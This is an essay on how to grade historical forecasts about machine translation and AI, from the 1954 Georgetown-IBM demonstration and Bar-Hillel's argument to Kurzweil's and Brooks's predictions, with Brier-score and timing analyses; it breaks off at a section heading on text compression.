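On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a Russian-English translation program to scientists and government officials in New York. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules. An operator who knew no Russian typed more than sixty sentences, on subjects from politics to metallurgy, onto punched cards in Roman letters. The program translated one every six or seven seconds. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

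The rules used numbered tags in the dictionary. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the program had to reverse the words. The entry for *gyeneral* carried the tag 21 and the entry for *mayor* carried the tag 110. Whenever the program met a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one it printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule chose between meanings of the Russian word *o*, which can mean "about" or "of". A tag on the word for "science" made the program choose "of" when *o* came after that word.

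The linguists had written the Russian sentences first and then chosen tag positions that would produce the right English. The demonstration therefore gave almost no evidence about how the program would handle text not prepared for it.

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", the electronic conversion of meaning between languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He limited the prediction to "important functional areas of several languages" and warned that it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He also estimated that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules.

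Other accounts applied the "three to five years" to different forecasts. In the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) reported that IBM would need that long to build a machine specially for translation, and that the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the "literary" side by then. In the *New York Herald Tribune*, Ubell (1954) reported Dostert as saying that machines would be able to read printed Russian without punched cards in that time. According to the modern website History of Information, some of the participants claimed that machine translation would be "a solved problem" within the same period.

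If Dostert's "may well" means a probability of about 60%, a miss has a Brier score of 0.36. If a grader reads the later version of his forecast as a 90% forecast, the same miss scores 0.81, which is more than twice as bad. The later version also omits his limit to certain subject areas.

### Checking the promise

Dostert's five years ended in January 1959. A few months earlier, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had visited nearly all the main American research groups. In his report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he described Georgetown's group as the largest in the country. One of its teams claimed to have a fully automatic, high-quality method for translating Russian chemistry papers. At a recent demonstration, however, the team had mostly used texts whose vocabulary and sentence structure it had already prepared. When it ran a text with only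 the vocabulary prepared, the translation was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical, though usually understandable.

Even on a modest reading, then, Dostert's forecast failed. The 30% margin from earlier studies extends the deadline only to the middle of 1960. A lack of money can't explain the miss either. Dostert attached no funding condition to his forecast, and funding was growing quickly. Bar-Hillel estimated that machine translation had the equivalent of about three full-time workers in 1952, with around $10,000 a year between them, and between 200 and 250 by the end of 1958, with spending of about $3 million that year.

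In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) writes that the demonstration raised expectations of high-quality automatic systems in the near future. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government had set up to review the research, compared progress with those expectations. The committee counted output as machine translation only if it was useful without human editing. By that standard, it reported, nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and there was no immediate prospect of it.

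American funding then collapsed. Slocum (1984) counts three government-funded projects left in the United States by 1973 and none by late 1975. But government agencies kept using the old systems because they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly. If rough but useful translation is enough to fulfil Dostert's forecast, the forecast came true by 1975 at the latest. The wait was then at most 21 years instead of the predicted 5, a ratio of at most 4.2.

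ALPAC's conclusion was partly a forecast too. JEIDA (1989), a review by a Japanese electronics industry association, argued that the report's forecasts of translation demand and technological progress were both wrong. ALPAC put no date on "immediate", so a grader can reasonably say that the committee was right about the next five years and wrong about the next twenty-five.

### "The box was in the pen"

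Bar-Hillel worked in the field he criticized. He believed that in June 1952 he had been the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. In an appendix to his survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he argued his case with a very short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play.

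1. Everyone who knows English well takes the pen in the story to be a playpen, without having to think about it.
2. Grammar and nearby words can't explain this choice. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the pen is a writing tool. "The inkstand was in the pen" has exactly the same words, but now the pen is an enclosure.
3. Readers choose correctly because they know how big things are. A toy box fits inside a playpen and doesn't fit inside a writing pen.
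4. A computer doesn't have this knowledge. To provide it for every such sentence, people would have to give the machine a "universal encyclopedia", which Bar-Hillel dismissed as "utterly chimerical".
5. Such sentences are rare in some scientific texts, but they do occur. Anyone who promises translations as good as a qualified translator's must therefore employ a person to correct the machine's output.

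The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Bar-Hillel's colleagues had asked why somebody couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the facts people know are in a sense infinite, because people infer new ones as they need them. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored either fact. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the situations where an intelligent person would.

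He also explained why early success had misled people. A twenty-word Russian sentence can have tens of thousands of possible English versions, because many of its words have more than one possible translation. If a program settles all but four words, each with three possible translations, 3⁴, or 81, versions remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities and seems nearly finished, but its methods can't settle the remaining words. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed from earlier authors. He wrote that the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent could never be done. This is a good criticism of Dostert's estimate, which went from six rules for sixty prepared sentences to a hundred rules for all of science.

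The scope of Bar-Hillel's claim varies. He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out the meaning of "pen" in the sentence. He called high-quality, fully automatic translation in general out of the question "for the foreseeable future" in the appendix, but unattainable "altogether" in the main survey. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

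In the main survey, Bar-Hillel also wrote that he didn't believe machines would ever produce consistently good translations unless their programs enabled them to learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word. This implies that machines that learn might succeed, which is hard to reconcile with his use of "imaginable".

### What failed and what may have held

Large language models now translate the story correctly, so the claim that no imaginable program could do this is false. When the target language has separate words for the two kinds of pen, the models choose the one for a playpen, and they can handle new sentences of the same type.

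A grader should still be careful about what counts as a counterexample. A programmer in 1960 could have added a rule that a pen with a box in it is always a playpen, and the program would then have got Bar-Hillel's sentence right. Bar-Hillel had ruled out tricks of this kind, which he called "arbitrary and ad hoc", because they would fail on the next example. A fair test therefore needs sentences that the system has not met before. That is especially important for language models, since the pen example has been in print for more than sixty years and has probably found its way into the text they learned from. (Later ambiguity tests descended from this example use many sentences.)

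The fourth step of the argument failed. Bar-Hillel assumed that for a machine to have encyclopedic knowledge, people would have to supply it and devise a scheme for using it. Language models became able to answer questions about which objects fit inside which others by learning to predict words in very large amounts of text, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them.

The third step, that choosing the correct meaning takes knowledge of the world, may well be right. A program that chooses correctly is no evidence against it, because the program may have that knowledge. Someone could object that a language model has only learned which words tend to occur together. One way to test this is to change the facts in the story, making the pen a giant's fountain pen and the toy box smaller than a matchbox, and see whether the translation changes too. A model that passes many such tests may still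 not know things the way people do, but it would at least be using information about size, as Bar-Hillel said a translator must.

His remark about learning has proved more accurate than his more famous claim. The hand-written rules of the 1950s never produced good translations, and the systems that eventually did were ones that learned.

### How to score "impossible"

One working program can refute Bar-Hillel's claim, but failed programs can't confirm it, because someone might still imagine a better one. The same is true of the claim that machines will never translate poetry well. A long run of failures by capable people only makes such a claim more believable. A mathematical proof can confirm that something is impossible, and Bar-Hillel thought he had something close to one, but his argument depended on a factual assumption about what people could put into a machine.

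Without a proof, a claim that something is impossible can be resolved only if it is false. A grader who counts only resolved claims will therefore be unfair to people who make such claims.

It is fairer to divide "never" into a series of dated claims. Imagine a sceptic in 1960 who gives a 2% chance that machines will pass a fair version of the pen test by each of six dates: 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2025. An optimist gives 90% for each date. Suppose that machines first pass between 2010 and 2025. The sceptic's Brier score is

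(5 × 0.02² + 0.98²) / 6 = 0.16

and the optimist's is

(5 × 0.90² + 0.10²) / 6 = 0.68

The sceptic was wrong about whether machines would ever do it but scores much better than the optimist, and also beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But the result depends heavily on the choice of dates. If the grader asks only about 2025, the sceptic scores 0.96 and the optimist 0.01. Someone deciding in 1961 whether to fund five more years of research would have needed the answers for the early dates, and on those Bar-Hillel was a better guide than Dostert.

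His view was also ordinary expert opinion for a long time. Tsujii (1990) wrote that all researchers admitted that fully automatic machine translation was impossible. But Slocum (1985) reports that Bar-Hillel himself gave up his strong opposition in 1971 and accepted that only users could define "high quality" and "fully automatic", according to their needs in each situation. A standard set by each user makes his claim far easier to refute than one set by the work of a qualified translator. By the users' standard, the claim was arguably already false, because American agencies were content with rough translations from Russian.

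### Japan's targets for 1990

In October 1981 Japan announced a national project to develop "fifth generation" computers for the 1990s (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). JIPDEC, a Japanese non-profit organisation for the development of computing, published the plan in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The new machines would reason logically from large stores of knowledge, and people could talk to them in everyday language. Researchers were to finish prototypes in 1990.

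JIPDEC asked for a machine translation system that could handle several languages and 100,000 words. Its translations should be 90% accurate, with people dealing with the remaining 10%. The system should help at every stage from writing the text to printing the translation, and the whole process should cost at most 30% as much as human translation.

These are the most precise figures in any of the three forecasts, but they are targets. Planners may set targets higher than they expect to reach, and JIPDEC gave no probability of reaching its own. A missed target is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than a missed prediction.

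It is also unclear whose results should count. The project started in 1982 and was due to last ten years. Halfway through, Fuchi (1987), who led the project, wrote in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* that it did "not directly include machine translation", although it did include research on processing human language. Fuchi expected the project's work to contribute to better translation systems later. A grader would have to conclude that the project did not build the system JIPDEC had described, but it is harder to say whether anyone in Japan had built one by 1992.

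Other groups in Japan were working on translation. Nagao (1993), in *The Japanese Experience*, describes a separate four-year government project, also begun in 1982, to translate abstracts between Japanese and English. Companies began marketing commercial systems in 1984 and had marketed more than ten by the time Nagao wrote. For the *JTEC Panel Report on Machine Translation in Japan* (Carbonell, Rich and colleagues, 1992), American experts visited 28 sites, mostly in November 1990, and found that 19 had been developing translation systems.

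Some of these products came close to parts of the target. In an undated account of such systems, the United Nations University says their dictionaries usually held 50,000 or more ordinary words, plus many specialised terms. Tsujii describes a Sharp product that combined a text scanner with English-Japanese translation at 12,000 words an hour, and reports that systems that relied on human help could reduce costs for suitable kinds of text. But these savings were not widespread. According to Hutchins (1990), only the largest translation organisations had installed the big systems, and freelance translators had hardly been affected. If a machine could have done their work for 30% of the price, many of them would surely have felt the effect.

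| Target | What it leaves undefined | Result by 1992, counting all of Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 words | Whether forms such as "go" and "went" count separately, and whether technical terms count | Probably met or nearly met, if technical terms count |
| 90% accuracy | Nearly everything (see below) | Can't be scored as written |
| 30% of the cost of human translation | Which texts, and how good the edited result must be | Not shown; savings on suitable texts only |
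| Help from writing to printing | How much of each stage the machine must do | Partly met |

Bar-Hillel's estimate of the size of the Russian vocabulary depended on what counts as a word. He put it at about 100,000 words counting only dictionary forms, but about a million counting every inflected form.

### What 90% accuracy could mean

JIPDEC didn't specify what the 90% was a percentage of. In a 10,000-word manual with 500 sentences of 20 words each, a program that gets 90% of the words right leaves 1,000 wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that a sentence has none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so about 440 sentences need correcting. If 90% of the sentences are right, only 50 need correcting. To achieve that with random errors, the program would have to get about 99.5% of the words right, which allows only about a twentieth as many wrong words as the first reading.

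The figure also gives every error equal weight, so a clumsy preposition counts as much as a missing "not", which could be dangerous in a manual. JIPDEC did not say what kind of text the system would translate, who would judge the result, or whether a correct translation that differed from the judge's own would count as an error.

An editor also has to find the bad 10%. If the machine can mark the passages that are likely to be wrong, the editor can go straight to them. Otherwise, the editor has to check everything against the original. If, say, careful checking takes 40% as long as translating from scratch, the translation would cost 40% of the human price even if the machine were free and the editor found nothing to fix. The system would then miss the cost target however well it met the accuracy target.

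Bar-Hillel had raised this problem in 1960. Some groups were willing to accept smooth output that was about 95% correct, and he objected that readers might not notice the wrong sentences because they would read as well as the right ones. He called such output low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". He preferred a machine that showed an editor several possible translations when it couldn't decide. JIPDEC also expected a person to finish the job, so the system it described would not have refuted Bar-Hillel's claim about full automation even if it had worked perfectly.

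JIPDEC's other language targets have a different weakness, which is that they measure a system's size instead of how well it works. They called for a question-answering system with at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules of inference, and a typewriter that took dictation and handled about 10,000 words. These sizes are easy to check, but a program with 10,000 rules can still give bad answers. Much like Dostert's hundred rules, the targets contain a hidden link claim that a system of a certain size will have a certain ability.

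### The three forecasts in 2026

Bar-Hillel proposed a good test for claims about machine translation. An outside body chooses a large and varied set of texts, the machine translates them, and someone carefully compares the results with a qualified human translator's work. He set the standard at the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. A modern version would add judges who read whole documents and don't know which translations came from a machine. They would need whole documents because a sentence can look fine alone but use the wrong name for something that appeared a page earlier.

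Language models now produce fluent and mostly accurate translations of news, letters and technical prose between widely used languages, without human editing. This refutes the 1962 claim that machines would never even approach the quality of qualified translators, but it does not show that the models equal the average qualified translator everywhere. They remain weaker in languages with little written text to learn from, and literary translation is harder to judge because so much depends on style. Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth mistakes applies to them more than to any earlier system, since their wrong sentences usually read as well as their right ones. It is still sensible to have a translator check a machine-translated contract or medical leaflet.

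Dostert's forecast missed its date, which was a central part of the promise. If a grader ignores the date, the forecast is true in 2026, because automatic translation works in many technical fields and many languages. The rule-based method he expected to extend proved unsuitable for high-quality translation.

Machine translation now easily meets the Japanese accuracy target for major languages if accuracy is counted word by word, and probably does so for ordinary prose if it is counted sentence by sentence. If a grader dates that success between 2016, when neural networks took over in large online translation services, and 2024, the actual wait was 3.9 to 4.8 times as long as the predicted one. The vocabulary target is no longer useful because language models build words from smaller pieces and have no fixed list of words they can translate. The machine's share of the cost is now very small,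 so whether a translation meets the 30% target depends almost entirely on how much human checking the customer wants.

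## Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions and the people who graded them

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who bet Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, published hundreds of predictions, and several people have graded them one by one. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, often in the present tense, and gave no probabilities. Kurzweil counted 94% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or nearly correct. Outside graders have put his success rate between 7% and 42%, though they did not all grade the same predictions.

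Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it, give their computers spoken commands, and commonly use translation software in phone calls with speakers of other languages. He expected that by 2019 people would interact with computers mainly through speech and gestures, keyboards would be rare, and deaf people would wear glasses that captioned what others were saying.

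Kurzweil had developed commercial speech recognition systems, but he based his timetable mostly on hardware. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that computing power per dollar grows exponentially and that the growth itself speeds up. He combined this trend forecast with a link claim, that machines with enough computing power would soon talk, translate and think. In 2009 computing power was roughly on schedule. Kurzweil had predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, which the programmer Dan Luu, who graded him in 2022, accepts as "technically true" but left unscored because Kurzweil did not define a calculation. The abilities were behind schedule, and software that could follow ordinary speech well took several more years.

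### Kurzweil's own marks

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that it was wrong to single out seven. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critical article in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie, reports Kurzweil's own tally. Kurzweil counted 89 as entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102. He counted three as partially correct, two as about ten years off, and one as wrong, though he said he had meant that one as a joke.

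In a later count of 147 predictions, Kurzweil marked 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% together. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, helped make that figure famous. Without the predictions marked essentially correct, the earlier count gives 82% and the later one 78%.

Kurzweil had a point about selection. Seven predictions that someone picked because they looked wrong can't show how the other 101 turned out. But a total can't show it either unless the grader publishes the verdicts behind it, and Kurzweil had not yet done so when Rennie wrote. He also asked for reviews free of bias and of "myopic interpretations" of his words. Rennie answered that Kurzweil's own defences often depended on reading his words very literally. (Kurzweil's reply to the article made much of the word "foolproof", which an editor had added by mistake after Rennie checked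 the text.)

### Volunteers and a strict reader

Stuart Armstrong, who had collected AI predictions with Sotala, avoided the selection problem by having volunteers grade all of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Most rated only some of the statements, and one rated all 172. Of all the ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed these percentages very little.

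A separate group of volunteers, who earned points on the website Youtopia, was much harsher, rating 30% of the predictions true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The predictions later became one of five case studies in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

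The predictions for 2019 did worse. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement, produced 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Armstrong asked them to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic, which had just moved many classes and meetings online. According to Slashdot's summary, they rated 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

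Luu worked alone and used a different list, the Wikipedia page that Diamandis had cited for the 86% figure. The page mixes predictions from several books and for several dates. Luu found 59 that were definite enough to score and marked 4 of them correct, or 7%. Counting three doubtful cases as correct raises that to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

| Grading | Predictions | Graders | Correct, at least weakly | The rest |
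|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Himself | 94% | 3% partially correct, 3% wrong or ten years off |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 | Himself | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 9 | 42% | 46% false, 12% undecided |
| Youtopia group | The same 172 | Not stated | 30% | 57% false, 13% undecided |
| Armstrong's later panel | 105 for 2019 | 34 | 24% | 67% false, 10% undecided |
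| Luu | 59 for various dates | 1 | 7% | 93% false, after leaving out unclear ones |

The two groups that graded the predictions for 2009 in Armstrong's project used the same scale, but their results differed by 12 percentage points. A gap of that size between two panels is therefore weak evidence about the forecaster.

### How far the graders agreed

For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong measured agreement by the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 2 if half choose "true" and half choose "false". The average was 0.97, compared with about 1.46 if the volunteers had picked ratings at random in the same overall proportions. They therefore agreed much more than they would have by chance, but their ratings often differed by a point or more.

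The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual presence, and rated all five false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eyes. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that not having a computer was rarely a problem for a student. The facts were well known, but the volunteers had to decide for themselves what counted as "rarely", and they may also have had different countries in mind.

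More than 46% of the volunteers chose "cannot decide" for a statement that it was "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions with different wiring. One reader objected that this was an obvious fact and hardly a prediction. The undecided share therefore includes claims that were too vague to judge, claims that did not forecast anything, and perhaps some that a volunteer didn't know enough to check. Armstrong also published the average rating, the spread and the undecided share for every statement in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, so that readers could look for such cases.

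Luu doubts that an online community's combined votes mean much, since such communities often endorse claims that are plainly wrong, and Armstrong had no procedure for catching mistakes. In another project, the consultancy Arb Research checked its graders' answers and offered a bounty for finding errors. Luu's objection is fair, but a lone grader also makes mistakes, and nobody can tell how much a second grader would have disagreed.

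### Where the totals part ways

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and Armstrong counted 172, largely because a grader has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. One prediction on Luu's list was that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it false because only the book-sized computers had come true and the sentence joins all four sizes with "and". A grader who split it into four claims would record one success and three failures, while one who read it as a claim that computers would come in many sizes would mark it true.

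Splitting a prediction can also give credit for a caveat. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the roads hadn't changed. Splitting hurt him on the phone calls and the other unanimous failures, because five misses came from a single mistake about virtual reality. Neither the hits nor the misses are independent, so the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 separate forecasts would.

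Kurzweil and his critics disagreed even more about how widespread a technology had to be for a prediction to count as correct. He had written that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used by 2009, and he insisted that they were. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey projecting that even in 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. But Luu points out that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999.

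Luu's example suggests that a reading of a prediction is too loose if it makes the prediction true on the day it was published. Rennie used the same reasoning to criticize Kurzweil's claim, in a 2005 talk, that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If that only meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already happening, because people in the audience probably had such devices in their pockets.

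The date is nearly as flexible. Kurzweil's scenarios for 2009 and 2019 are ten years apart, so one reader may take "2009" to mean that year and another to mean the nearest decade, from about 2004 to 2014. Thirteen of Kurzweil's 102 successes count only because he allowed a few years' leeway. Under the 30% margin from earlier studies, a prediction about 2009 would count as correct if it came true between 2006 and 2012, and one about 2019 if it came true between 2013 and 2025.

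Graders have good reason not to be too generous with predictions that came true late. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil said he began studying the speed of technological change because technology businesses so often fail through bad timing. A company that entered the market in 2009 expecting widespread speech translation would have had little use for a forecast that was right about 2020.

Finally, the graders differed on whether easy predictions should count. In 2020 Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. The statement they rated most accurate, with an average of 1.3, was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes tended to be equally safe, such as the absence of an economic collapse and the wide use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading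 in 1999. Luu therefore rejects the defence that a low score is respectable for such bold forecasts, because the predictions that came true were mostly safe ones.

A baseline would help settle this. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, but his readers asked what chance would mean for open-ended predictions like these, and he had no firm answer. Someone who had read the book at school when it came out remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. If that copy is found, the notes could serve as a baseline, though they would record only one teenager's judgments.

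Assigning each prediction a 90% chance, as for Kahn and Wiener's list, gives a rough idea of overconfidence. Leaving out the undecided ratings, Kurzweil's Brier score based on the volunteers' verdicts is about 0.43 for 2009 and 0.60 for 2019, both far worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%.

### The language predictions under each rule

The same rules produce very different results for individual language predictions. The table applies three of these rules to the year Kurzweil named, then gives a verdict for December 2026.

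| Prediction | Somebody could do it in the stated year | Common practice in the stated year | Common practice within the 30% margin | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People give computers spoken commands (2009) | True, and already true in 1999 | False | Arguable: voice assistants reached phones in 2011 | True |
| People commonly use translation software in phone calls (2009) | Barely true | False | False | Late: it works, but how common it is depends on which calls count |
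| People create most text by dictation (2009) | True, and already true in 1999 | False | False | Still false |
| People deal with computers mainly by speech and gestures (2019) | True | False, unless touchscreen swipes are gestures | The same | The same |

Luu gave Kurzweil the point for spoken commands, but called it a "no" in spirit because the software worked so badly in 2009. Programs that obeyed spoken commands were already on sale in 1999, so the prediction fails the test Luu applied to the pilots' displays. It was Kurzweil's clearest success in language under Luu, the strictest grader, but as worded it was not much of a forecast.

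Kurzweil defended his prediction about translated phone calls by pointing to smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009, though he admitted that one could quibble about how common their use was. The objection is a serious one, because "commonly" was the only part of the prediction that specified how widespread the technology would be. Luu graded an older version, which lacked the word "commonly" and put translating telephones in the early 2000s. Luu still marked it false, saying that the technology was basically hopeless in 2010 and that even in 2022 it produced comically bad translations, though it could help a tourist get around.

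Kurzweil's prediction about dictation fails under every grading rule that requires most people to use it. He had been too early about speech recognition before. Luu's list includes his prediction of a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, and he had founded a company in 1982 to build one. Luu dates usable speech recognition, with major corrections, to about 2013. If Kurzweil made the prediction when he founded the company, the technology took about ten times as long as he expected.

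### Late or wrong

As Armstrong notes, many of Kurzweil's predictions seem to be the kind that stay true once they come true. His score should therefore rise with time even if he had no foresight, so each late success needs to be reported with its waiting-time ratio.

The ratio for translation depends on whose judgement we accept. A reader who returned to Armstrong's first post in 2020 wrote that translation apps for ordinary conversation had really come true only within the last few years. If that means 2017 to 2020, Kurzweil's ten-year forecast took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as he expected. If the software has to work inside a phone call, 2024 is a better date, because Samsung began selling phones that year that translate both sides of a call as people speak, and the ratio is 2.5. Common use should be judged by how often people use the software when they don't share a language, since most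 calls are between people who do.

Kurzweil's dictation prediction came true late for the technology and, so far, hasn't come true for people's habits. Language software in 2026 transcribes ordinary speech with few errors, but people still don't dictate most of what they write. Speaking a private message aloud on a bus is awkward, and many people prefer to see a sentence take shape as they type it. Better software will not remove those reasons. The same is true of his prediction for 2019 about talking to computers. Chatbots that could hold a spoken conversation arrived in 2023, which gives a ratio of 1.2, comfortably within the margin, but people still do most of their computing with keyboards and touchscreens.

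Armstrong suggested that Kurzweil's predictions might all come true ten years late, or might all take twice as long as he said. The predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 can't be used to distinguish these two ideas, because both give 2019. His predictions for 2019 can be used, because they would come true in 2029 if he was ten years late and in 2039 if everything takes twice as long.

Spoken conversation fits neither, because it was only about four years late. Kurzweil's accuracy may differ by subject. The reader who came back in 2020 thought he had consistently overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, including a prediction that neural networks would be widely used. That prediction also named genetic algorithms, a method loosely modelled on evolution, which are far less important than neural networks in 2026. A grader who requires every part of a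 prediction to be true would therefore have to mark it false.

### Rodney Brooks and the "next big thing"

Kurzweil's graders had to turn prose into claims years after he wrote it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks prepared for grading from the start. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. (That was half a year after the transformer paper, so they are slightly too late to count as forecasts made before transformers.)

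Brooks gives each prediction one or more labels. "NET 2023" means no earlier than 2023, "BY 2027" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050. Like Kurzweil, he gives no probabilities. He keeps the original wording and dates and writes his verdicts in a separate column. In his first review, *Predictions Scorecard*, he said green would mark a prediction that was exactly right, red one that was too pessimistic and blue one that was too optimistic.

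The labels remove most arguments about dates, but a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right. It is wrong only if the event happens early, so it counts as right even if the event never happens. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he still expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. He had foreseen the problem in his first review, where he said he might recolour such predictions light blue if years went by and nothing happened. A forecast with both labels is more informative because it is wrong if the event comes either too early or too late.

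Brooks's most important prediction about AI has both. He wrote that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is behind most of the progress in AI since 2012. Brooks added that somebody was already working on the next big thing, that papers about it existed, and that many earlier claims to have found it would prove wrong.

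At the start of 2023, Brooks thought the big development he had predicted might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. A year later, Brooks (2024) counted his prediction as correct, citing large language models and the transformer paper of June 2017, but admitted that he had been lucky with both the year and the paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also treated the prediction as fulfilled. In his latest annual scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answers whether he saw language models coming with "No and yes". He had expected something big on about that schedule but had no idea what it would be.

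The obvious objection is that large language models are deep learning. Brooks writes in the same scorecard that they are built on top of such networks, with many more layers. His other 2018 predictions also suggest that he had a departure from deep learning in mind. He expected the popular press to report by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and investors to realise, no earlier than 2021, that a business needed more than deep learning applied to some new field. Neuro-symbolic AI would have fitted that expectation much better than a larger neural network does.

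On the other hand, new methods in AI nearly always contain old ones. Deep learning used a model of the neuron from around 1960 and a training method researchers had worked out by the early 1980s, yet few people would deny that it was a big thing in 2012. The transformer was a new design with abilities that earlier networks lacked. Language models easily qualify if "beyond" only means "after".

The stricter reading seems closer to what Brooks wrote in 2018. On that reading the prediction is still open, and it will come true if something other than deep learning takes over by the end of 2027. On the looser reading it came true in 2023, but then his remark about earlier claims is harder to defend, because anyone who called large language models the next big thing in 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 caused great excitement, was right. Brooks can reply that general agreement came only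 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month before his window opened.

Even on the looser reading, the prediction wasn't trivial. Suppose that big new things in AI arrive at random, about once every ten years. The chance that none arrives from 2018 to 2022 is e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%, and the chance that at least one arrives in the next five years is 39%, so the chance of both is about 24%. Brooks beat this crude baseline on timing. But he forecast only how often AI produces new fashions, and someone reading the prediction in 2018 would have learned nothing from it about what machines would soon do with language.

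Brooks graded himself more harshly on a capability forecast. In 2018 he predicted a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into repeated patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. At the start of 2024 he said that half of this had happened, because ChatGPT didn't fall into recognisable patterns, though it remembered only the current conversation. In January 2026 he marked the prediction as too optimistic. He wanted some memory of past events, and probably a model that kept updating itself, before he would accept that an agent understood "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

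The original prediction doesn't mention any of that. In 2024, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT remember details from earlier conversations, and in 2025 it extended this to users' past chats, so a grader who kept to the wording could reasonably have called the prediction correct and on time. Brooks interpreted his own wording generously when language models arrived but strictly when they gained memory features. This suggests that even a forecaster who sets fixed dates and reviews the predictions every year should let someone else judge the doubtful cases.

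## Text compression as a forecast of machine intelligence

In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed measuring how well a program predicts English text. A program that needed 1.3 bits per character or less would count as having artificial intelligence. This numerical threshold leaves less room for argument than Brooks's criterion of remembering a conversation. Mahoney's proposal is a link claim, and he soon paired it with a trend forecast about how much text a program would have to learn from to reach the threshold. Programs got below 1.3 bits per character within ten years, but hardly anyone would have called them intelligent.

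### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same problem

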